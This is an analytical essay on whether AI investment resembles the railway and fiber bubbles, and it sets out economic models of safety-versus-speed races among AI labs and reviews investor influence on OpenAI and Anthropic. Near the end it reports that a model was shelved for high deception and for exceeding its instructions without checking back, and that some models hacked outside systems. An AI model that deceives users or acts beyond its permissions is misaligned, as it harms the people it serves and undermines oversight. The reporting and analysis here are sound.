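By Peterson's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic must raise their combined revenue from about $130 billion to between $1.4 trillion and $5.4 trillion within ten years to justify their valuations. That requires growth of 27% to 45% a year, and the labs have been growing much faster than that. Railway investors were counting on about 47% a year for six years and got roughly 14%. The revenue the labs need is about 1% to 5% of world output, whereas the railways needed more than 10% of Britain's. So the labs' investors are counting on less than the railway investors did.

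Much of the fiber laid in the 1990s carried no traffic, while customers are using nearly all of today's AI chips. The railways are a more relevant warning, because trains ran on the new lines and average revenue per mile across the network still fell 40% between 1845 and 1850. AI chips could similarly stay in use but earn less each year if the price of using models falls faster than the cost of running them.

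A railway or fiber cable can still be used if customers arrive many years late, but AI chips may last only one to three years, according to CITP. Roberts estimates in *AI and the railway mania* that chips and other computing hardware make up roughly 60% of AI infrastructure spending. If demand arrived eight years late, as in the fiber example, most of what the money had bought would be scrap. Short lifetimes do have one advantage for investors, which is that a glut of chips will shrink quickly once companies stop replacing them, whereas an unwanted railway keeps competing with its neighbours for decades.

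The historian William Quinn notes that a bursting bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they did in the 1840s (Harford 2025, *Are bubbles good, actually?*). AI companies began by spending their own profits but now borrow heavily. Baily, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers in the late 1990s, and a co-author still think an AI crash wouldn't cause a crisis like the one in 2008 (Baily 2026). The BIS is more worried, pointing out that the canal, railroad and internet booms ended in recessions (Axios, *The AI boom's historical warning*). Some private lending funds with AI borrowers have already had to sell assets to repay investors who wanted their money back.

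The Times of London counted 1,263 new railway projects in 1845, whereas a handful of very profitable companies do most of the building for AI. These companies could survive losses that would have bankrupted a Victorian railway or a fiber company. Having fewer builders doesn't prevent overbuilding, which *The AI investment race* put at about 1.5 times the efficient level. With so few customers, suppliers would also lose a large part of their sales if even one of these companies cut its budget.

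### Whether bubbles are useful

Some people accept that AI is a bubble and welcome it. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, considers financial bubbles bad but thinks industrial ones may be good. Harford explains the theory behind this view, which is that sensible investors fund too little innovation because innovators keep so little of the value they create, and a mania makes up the shortfall.

Suppose a network costs $100 to build, will earn its owners $60 and will give everyone else $200 of benefits. Investors who forecast correctly won't build it, and society misses a net gain of $160. If they wrongly expect to earn $110, they will build it and lose $40, but everyone else will be $200 better off. If the network cost more than $260, building it would be a waste even after counting the benefits to everyone else.

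Critics doubt that people following a crowd will build the right things. Quinn blames the railway mania for Britain's badly designed rail network, which still causes problems. Much of Europe instead planned its railways centrally. Odlyzko (2016) replies that planners in the 1840s shared the investors' mistaken ideas and would probably have done even worse.

The crashes also hurt people who never bought a share. The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* links Britain's canal mania to the commercial crisis of 1793 and reports that one in five canals still couldn't pay a dividend 25 years after the craze. Yet the canals made coal cheaper to move, which helped the Industrial Revolution.

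The argument that overspending leaves useful assets behind after a crash is weaker for AI than for railways, because so much of the money goes on short-lived chips. Open-weight models would outlast a crash, however, and could be very valuable. A defence of overspending on AI also has to count any harm the technology does, including any risk of human extinction, which did not arise with canals.

### Overestimated markets and unlimited prizes

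Investors in the earlier booms seem to have overestimated finite markets, rather than bet on a prize so large that price didn't matter. Railway shareholders hoped for dividends of perhaps 10%. Buyers of eToys shares made an extravagant bet on the toy market, valuing the company at about 250 times its yearly revenue, but even that valuation was only 35% above that of Toys "R" Us, the biggest ordinary toy chain.

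The hundred-day claim came closer to unbounded-payoff reasoning because it set no end date for the growth. Ten years of doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic almost 100 billion times, so anyone who believed the claim would think no amount of fiber was too much. But people could measure traffic, and the measurements showed that the claim was wrong, whereas nobody can yet measure the profits from AGI.

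Ordinary optimism was enough to cause these crashes, so a crash in AI shares wouldn't show that unbounded-payoff reasoning had caused it. The earlier booms also can't show how much more investors would invest if they believed the payoff had no limit.

An AGI believer can object that Odlyzko's ballpark test assumes the economy stays the same size, while AGI would make it larger. Railway enthusiasts had a milder version of this idea. They thought the new technology would make everything happen faster, and talked of "railway speed" much as investors in the 1990s talked of "internet time". The railway enthusiasts were roughly right about how large the network would become, but wrong by decades about when. Victorian investors expected 4% a year from fairly safe investments, and at that rate £1 that arrives 50 years late is worth about 14p.

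## Speed and safety in models of the AI race

When Victorian investors built too many railways, they bore most of the cost themselves. Overspending on AI could do wider harm if labs rush and skip safety work. A catastrophe would hurt people who never invested, and it could also destroy the prize the labs were racing for. Economists and philosophers have modelled this kind of race, and their models differ on how bigger prizes, more labs and more funding affect the danger.

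### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that many later models take as their starting point. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

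In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's "enmity" toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams are racing and none of them knows how skilled it or any other team is. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × se/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

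s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that comes out above 1.

With µ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so worries less about what its own AI would do. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk, but five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster.

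Teams in the model take more risks when they have more information. If each of the two teams in the first example knew its own skill, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 67%, because a team that knew it was weak would cut safety to compensate. When teams know their own skill, adding teams can make the race safer. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Skill matters so much at that µ that only unskilled teams cut safety, and an unskilled team is unlikely to beat four others.

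### Why a bigger prize has a limited effect

Armstrong and colleagues don't vary the size of the prize directly, but their measure of enmity depends on it. Enmity is the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference in value between winning and a disaster. Suppose a team values losing at 0 and a disaster at −100. Enmity is then 100/200, or 0.5, if the team values winning at 100, and 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91, if it values winning at 1,000.

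For two teams with µ at 1, that change raises the chance of disaster from zero to 45%. An infinite prize would raise enmity to 1 and the chance of disaster to 50%. The effect of a larger prize levels off because a team that cuts safety is also less likely to collect the prize if it wins. By contrast, in a contest without catastrophe, a prize ten times larger can bring ten times the spending.

The result is different for a shareholder who counts only money. Their shares become worthless if the lab loses or if there is a disaster, so enmity is 1 whatever the size of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in this model hurts every firm equally. A real disaster would presumably harm shareholders much more than the loss of their shares would, but a lab's accounts would not show how much.

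### How more money can make a race safer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Splitting a fixed pool of money among more firms therefore brings AGI sooner and makes catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives.

They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. One of the economists, Wioletta Dziuda, explains that "whether they're in the market or not, they're affected anyway" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that drops out still faces the catastrophe and gives up its chance of winning.

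Giving each firm more money speeds up AGI in every case. It makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more dangerous when there are more.

A simpler model with the same trade-off helps explain this. Suppose a lab gains 100 if it builds a safe AGI first, and every lab loses 100 in a catastrophe. The chance that the winner causes a catastrophe equals the share of its budget it spent on speed. Each lab's chance of reaching AGI each year is proportional to the amount it spends on speed, and is about 5% for a lab that spends all of a small budget on speed. Labs discount the future at 5% a year. The table compares small budgets with budgets ten times larger.

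| Number of labs | Chance of catastrophe, small budgets | Chance of catastrophe, large budgets | Average wait, small budgets | Average wait, large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 42 years | 4.7 years |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | 15 years | 1.4 years |

With two labs and small budgets, AGI is worth about 14 on average to each lab when it arrives, so both would like it sooner. If it is 42 years away, a lab gains a lot by hurrying. With large budgets, AGI will arrive within a few years anyway, so the labs gain less from extra speed and can take more precautions.

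With five labs, each expects to lose about 12 when AGI arrives, so all of them benefit from delay, which restrains them a little. Large budgets weaken this restraint because AGI will then arrive soon whatever one lab does. A lab that slows down delays AGI only briefly and gives up some of its chance of winning. A lab that quit would expect to lose about 27 instead of 12.

If the prize were 1,000 instead of 100, the risk with five labs on small budgets would rise from 27% to 43%. But the critical number would also rise, from three to 12, so AGI would again be worth having for five labs, and larger budgets would reduce the risk slightly. In this model, believing in a huge prize makes the race more dangerous but extra funding less harmful.

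Extra money from investors could let two or three well-run existing labs pay for both speed and safety, but funding a new lab adds a rival. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. However, nobody knows the critical number of competitors for real labs, since it depends on how much the labs value winning and how much they fear a catastrophe.

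Even when extra money makes AGI safer, it shortens the time that governments and outside researchers have to prepare. The simple model leaves out this lost time, which could easily matter more than a three-point fall in risk.

### One reckless lab

In contest models without catastrophe, one lab that believes the prize is enormous has a limited effect on total spending, but it could have a much larger effect on safety. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make a player more competitive, and the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

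In this setting a cautious player can't reduce the danger while a rival is reckless, so it might as well match the rival. In equilibrium everyone chooses the same restrictions, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine how loose those can be. Ordinary contests differ because matching a rival's spending costs money, whereas loosening restrictions is free. If Polborn is right, one lab whose investors believe in unbounded payoffs could lower safety standards everywhere, even if no other lab's investors shared that belief.

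Polborn also concludes that two rivals are the worst case and that more players make the race less reckless, contrary to most of the other models. A small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many players. But this depends on the prize. In Polborn's equilibrium condition, the pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(N − 1) × π / (N × (N + π))

where N is the number of players and π is the value of winning to the most reckless one, relative to its loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth half as much as avoiding catastrophe, the pressure falls from 0.10 with two players to 0.07 with five. If winning is worth 100 times as much, it rises from 0.49 to 0.76. So if the most reckless lab believes in a vast prize, having more rivals makes matters worse here too.

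### Gan's takeoff model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds a quantitative model of a race between three labs during a "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Five percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

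Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its AI at each level of ability. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If they survive, one lab wins a prize worth as much as the ordinary value of all three combined. A year's head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Gan works out how fast the labs go by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk, for a lab to accept it. If the three labs decided together, they would accept a month's delay that cut cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, because that is their monthly discount rate.

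A lab deciding alone needs a bigger cut, partly because it counts only its own loss from the danger it adds. That loss is a third of the three labs' combined loss, so the cut would have to be three times as large, or 0.75 points. Delaying would also shift some of the lab's chance of winning the prize to its rivals, which raises the required cut by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
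|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs count all the danger they add, but speed still helps win the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs count only their own losses, and speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 69 percentage points. If the contest were removed first, so that speed no longer helped labs win the prize, the chance would fall by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. If labs instead started by counting all the danger they add, that would achieve most of the reduction, and removing the contest afterward would account for only 39%. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the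 danger it adds responds three times as strongly to the prize as a lab that counts all of it.

The common rule in the table is the pace that maximizes the labs' combined value, ignoring everyone else's losses. On Gan's figures, that value is on average more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, even after discounting for the longer wait. An investor who owned equal shares of all three labs should therefore want them to slow down together.

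### What Gan assumed

These figures depend on assumptions, so they don't show that the prize is making real labs race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability. Gan then chose how strongly a head start affects the odds so that the model would produce that spending. The first row of the table is therefore an input, and the other rows hold only if the inputs are right.

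If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average share that Gan attributes to the contest falls from 65% to 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and the danger that labs ignore would be enough, without the contest, to make them use more than half their computing power for capability. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5% to 10%, though those estimates didn't assume a full-speed takeoff.

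Changing the size of the prize has a large effect at first. When Gan makes it a third as large and keeps everything else fixed, racing labs use 8.4% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. When the prize is three times as large, they use 95%, which is all that is left after safety research, and the chance rises to 81%. An infinite prize would only double the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest, from 7.5 to 15 points.

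More labs also raise the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. Two labs would take about 28 months and have a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would take under 15 months and have an 81% chance. For these figures, Gan assumes that, at any given pace, three labs together are no more dangerous than two. If each extra lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested.

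One lab acting carefully on its own reduces the risk only a little. If it slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals cut their spending on capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can convince others it will go slowly, because they expect its competitors to slow down in response.

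Requiring more safety work also helps only partly. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing labs would increase the share they use for capability to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also set the pace.

Gan finds that labs could remove the pressure without limiting speed if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would affect the pace of all. Gan concedes that real labs publish late and keep some work private, and that their findings would also reach foreign rivals.

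### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a lab wouldn't hold back if its rival were about to go ahead anyway, however bad the catastrophe it risked.

Tan compares being the first to deploy AGI with being second. Let V be the value of AGI, p the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, D each player's loss from a catastrophe, and S the share of the value that goes to the second player. The two payoffs are

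First: (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

Second: S × p × V − (1 − p) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p) × D, appears in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than

I / ((1 − 2S) × p)

Suppose that deployment costs 10, there is an 80% chance that AGI is safe, each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the second player gets none of the value. A player should deploy once AGI is worth 12.5. If it is worth 100, the first player expects to lose 130 and the second expects to lose 200, so both would rather be first. The first player expects a profit only if AGI is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 262.5 the "suicide region". A catastrophe ten times worse would raise the upper limit to about 2,500 and leave the lower limit unchanged.

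A player who thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects to lose 210 by deploying its own AGI, assuming that AGI is worth nothing, and 300 by letting the rival deploy first. This reason gets stronger as the catastrophe gets worse. A lab that is afraid of AI could therefore race as hard as one that wants the profit, just as Pascal's mugger can use a large enough threat instead of a promise.

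The result relies on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at once. In the example, suppose instead that waiting brings a 50% chance that neither player deploys, in which case nobody gains or loses anything. Waiting then has an expected loss of 100, compared with 130 for going first. The size of the catastrophe matters again, because waiting can now prevent it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related objection that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

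Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025 for two players who haven't yet started racing. In their model, cooperation can last if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan considers a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will rush.

Real labs can often see what their rivals release, but not always what they are training. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Evenly matched firms both pause if they are slightly past that point but race if they are far past it, presumably because safety research would take too long to catch up. According to Gan's summary, a high enough risk rules out endless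 racing, and firms find it harder to slow down together when they can hide their capabilities. The size of the danger can therefore restrain firms that can watch and respond to each other.

### What investors can change

The models differ in what they treat as the cause of danger.

| Model | Bigger prize | More labs | More money for each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More dangerous, up to a limit | Usually more dangerous | Not covered |
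| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Assumed to be very large | Faster and more dangerous | Faster; safer with few labs, more dangerous with many |
| Polborn | More reckless, up to a limit | Less reckless only if the prize is small | Not covered |
| Gan | Faster and more dangerous, up to a limit | More dangerous | Not covered |
| Tan | Players deploy once it passes a threshold | Catastrophe still cancels out | Not covered |

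The prize in these models is what winning is worth to the lab, so an investor can affect the danger only by changing that value or by supplying extra money. Only Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say what extra money would do. In Gan's model, each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever investors think.

All five also assume that a lab has to give up some speed to be safer. That is reasonable when safety researchers and product teams compete for the same chips, but less so when customers refuse to buy an AI that misbehaves, because safety work then also makes the product easier to sell.

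### Sharing the prize

Labs have little reason to cut corners if a rival's success is nearly as good as their own. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity is then close to zero and teams choose full safety. Tan calculates what share of AGI's value the second player would have to receive for AGI to be deployed only when that benefits the two players together. In the example above, that share is about 49%. A 40% share would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to only 62.5, but the two players together would benefit only if AGI were worth more than 512.5.

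Tan also proposes requiring a lab to post a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed an AGI without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much if the catastrophe were global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

Tan suggests sharing the prize through O'Keefe and colleagues' windfall clause. But that clause sends part of a winner's profit to humanity in general, so a rival lab's shareholders would get almost none of it. If the winner in Tan's example gave half of AGI's value to outsiders, the threshold would only double, to 25. If it gave that half to its rival instead, neither lab would have any reason to go first.

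## What investors have asked of labs and what labs have done

In models of the AI race, investors can affect safety only by changing how much winning is worth to a lab or how much money the lab has. Real investors can also attach conditions to their money, press for growth, bid up researchers' pay or fund a new rival. Investors clearly changed OpenAI's legal structure and the number of labs, but the evidence that they made any lab faster or less careful is much weaker.

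### The conditions on OpenAI's money

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors learned how little control they had when the board of the nonprofit that ran the company fired Altman without asking them. The board took him back within days, after Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered him a job and about nine in ten employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him there.

Those employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors. One former employee who signed the letter later said that people had millions of dollars at stake and kept discussing how the crisis would affect the sale. OpenAI's lawyers called it outrageous to suggest that staff had signed for the money. The former employee also said that many signers simply feared the company would collapse. Still, even without a request from investors, the high share price gave staff a reason to side against a board whose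 duty was to the mission.

Investors in the next two funding rounds wanted protection, and OpenAI reportedly let them reclaim up to $26.6 billion if it didn't end the nonprofit's control by certain dates. That equals all of the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 and half of the $40 billion round of spring 2025. SoftBank could reportedly cut its $30 billion investment by $10 billion. SoftBank hadn't yet paid most of that money, so this was largely a right to withhold it.

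The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could block OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. Former employees, Nobel laureates and more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups opposed the plan. OpenAI gave it up on May 5, 2025.

Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a 13-page letter defending the revised plan. They stressed the company's need to raise capital and wrote that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of its unusual governance. The lawyers had an interest in saying so because they were trying to persuade Bonta to allow the change. Bloomberg had earlier reported that investors offered more than OpenAI wanted in the October 2024 round. Both accounts could be true, because a round can attract more money than the company wants even if many investors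 turn it down.

This is the best-documented case of investors changing a lab's conduct, with a sum of money, a condition and a deadline. But the reported conditions concerned who would control OpenAI and who would get its profits. They didn't set a date for any model or limit what OpenAI could spend on safety.

### What the investors got

Investors had reportedly asked for an end to the nonprofit's control, but the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors and can fire them. SoftBank's finance chief nevertheless said of the revised plan that "nothing has really changed" for SoftBank. SoftBank may have cared mainly about its shares, and it may also have expected the nonprofit to interfere very little, since the same people then sat on both boards.

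Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns. They may have wanted these without expecting unlimited returns, because some later investors had caps low enough that an ordinary success could reach them, and ordinary shares are easier to sell.

The restructuring also changed the directors' duties. Under the old operating agreement, the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance mission and profit, and legal scholars found no case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its purpose. Not for Private Gain, a group opposed to the restructuring, judged that the May plan would abolish one of six existing safeguards, the profit caps, and still put the other five at risk.

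The attorneys general restored some of this before the deal closed in October 2025. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and a safety committee at the nonprofit can stop a release. So the deal gave investors a better claim on the profits but no right to demand that OpenAI move faster.

Amazon's February 2026 deal came closer to a condition on speed, because $35 billion of its $50 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Once Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, reaching the milestone became the only way to get that money before 2027. That gives OpenAI a reason to hurry, though there is no public sign that it has.

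### Bidding for researchers

In mid-2025, the investor Sequoia Capital linked the bidding for AI researchers to belief in a huge prize. Its essay *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* described pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and seemingly billions for a few people. Unlike athletes, AI researchers have short contracts, so a rival can hire them at any time. The essay argued that "when the prize is as big as the perceived AI prize is", companies will bid staggering amounts for anything scarce that they need to win it.

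But the essay named Google and Meta as the companies most concerned with talent, and both could pay for it out of their own profits. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab. Zuckerberg and Meta's directors may have believed in an enormous prize, but Meta didn't need venture capitalists to believe in it too.

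Outside investors matter more at labs that pay their staff in shares. A 0.01% stake in Anthropic was worth $6 million when investors valued the company at $60 billion, and $150 million at its listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. A lab with a high valuation can therefore make very large offers to staff without spending cash, and its existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution.

This bidding may not speed up AI as a whole, because a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta helps Meta but slows OpenAI. The researcher also brings know-how to Meta, which narrows the gap between the two labs and could make both hurry. High pay may also attract people to AI from other fields, but some of them will go into safety research.

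### Growth targets

Investors reward growth. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* described a private meeting in San Francisco where Anthropic told potential investors that its revenue was growing fast, but at a slowing rate. Some attendees concluded that the company would have to limit its target valuation. A lab that wants a high share price therefore has a reason to keep revenue growing quickly. But it can do that by finding more customers or more computing power for its existing models, so pressure for growth doesn't always push a lab to build a stronger model.

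In June 2026, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted "brutal quarterly earnings calls" if rivals beat Anthropic. The company had been listed for barely two weeks by early December, so the prediction hasn't been properly tested. Shareholders can't outvote the founders, though, and the company already had plenty of cash. OpenAI is still losing money and has to keep raising capital, which should give its investors more influence.

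Anthropic's prospectus offers some evidence of what the company thinks investors want to hear. Mowshowitz found that the company played down the danger of its technology and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The prospectus still warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The State of AI points out that talk of extinction used to help Anthropic's brand, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. A warning made for legal reasons is weak evidence of how carefully a lab will act.

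### Money for new labs

Investors have had a clearer effect on the number of labs. According to Sequoia, the cost of training had reduced the field to about five serious contenders by 2024. A year later, new contenders had emerged, including Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek. The first two could hardly have existed without outside investors, while DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund.

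The backers of Safe Superintelligence weren't demanding quick products, and the company had promised to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. But it also said it would advance its AI's abilities as fast as it could while keeping safety ahead. Even very patient investors add a competitor when they fund a new lab, and in most of the models of the race, more competitors make it more dangerous.

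Anthropic is probably the best example of a new lab entering the race because of extreme expected-value reasoning. Bankman-Fried's FTX supplied most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in the spring of 2022. Without that money, Anthropic might have been much smaller for a while, although Google was ready to invest about $300 million within a year.

Money from its largest backer didn't make Anthropic rush. Anthropic had a working version of its Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. ChatGPT seems to have affected the timing more than the backer's beliefs did.

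### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic promises to delay development only when it thinks that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

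Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It had also hoped that governments and other labs would adopt similar rules, but few had. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

Critics took the change as a sign that labs keep voluntary promises only until they become a burden. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models, had seen a draft and worried that without a fixed line at which a lab must stop, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

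Neither Anthropic's reasons nor Painter's objection concerned investors, and no evidence has emerged that an investor asked for the change. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks before the change, which could suggest investor influence. But investors had raised the company's valuation from about $60 billion to $380 billion in roughly a year while the old promise was still in force, with little sign that it worried them.

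Investors could still have mattered indirectly, by funding the rivals that Anthropic gave as its reason for not waiting. The State of AI reports that Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and later resigned, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. This is one person's opinion, reported secondhand, but it fits the company's own explanation.

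In the same month, Anthropic accepted a large commercial risk to keep safeguards on its model. After Amodei refused to remove them, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which largely cut it off from defence work, SAN reported. A company concerned only with its share price would probably have given in.

### A shelved model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, and it could have brought in a lot of revenue.

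OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors' hopes always push a lab to release whatever it has, but it is only one case. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). A successor, GPT-6.2, came out in November, so the delay for customers was short. A company concerned only with profit might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its permissions is a poor product.

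The day after the announcement, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that the story broke during Altman's speech at a product launch. If the report is right, OpenAI was careless with some models in the same year that it was careful with another, while its shareholders stayed much the same.

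### Calls for slower development

Two weeks before OpenAI shelved the model, the heads of several labs called for slower progress. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", Amodei wrote on September 12. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Altman and Elon Musk backed the call, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

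Altman also postponed OpenAI's listing. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quoted him as saying that safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public" and reported him saying that the company felt no pressure to list. He said OpenAI had put up with such a complicated structure because it had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". That structure includes the nonprofit's control, which some investors had tried to end a year earlier.

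Safety may not have been his only reason, and it is an easier one to give the public than a weak market. Ma reported that in June OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay, mainly because of SpaceX's listing, after which SpaceX shares had jumped and then tumbled.

A lab gives up little by calling for a slowdown that depends on everyone else, since it can sincerely want a common limit and still race until there is one. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus promises the embedded evaluators regardless of what other labs do, but makes no such promise about slowing down. Altman spoke of a possible pact between companies and, ideally, foreign governments.

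### The White House accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it was not an agreement to slow down. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Basu reported that the one-page document called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding".

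The accord includes no speed limit or penalties. In Gan's model, it wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a success, saying the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

At first the accord had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027 and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

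Audits could still make labs safer by finding problems that a company would otherwise miss or ignore. A cautious board could also cite them if shareholders complained. But an investor who wanted the fastest possible progress had little reason to object to the accord. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

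### How investors responded

If investors mainly demanded speed, these events should have cost the labs money. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Anthropic was still seeking a $2 trillion valuation just after Amodei called for a slowdown. Two months later, Oreskovic reported a listing price of $1.5 trillion, which was lower but 55% more than investors had paid in May.

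Revenue growth alone could explain the increase, so it doesn't show that investors welcome caution. They may also have doubted that Anthropic would slow down, given the prospectus's statements about acting alone.

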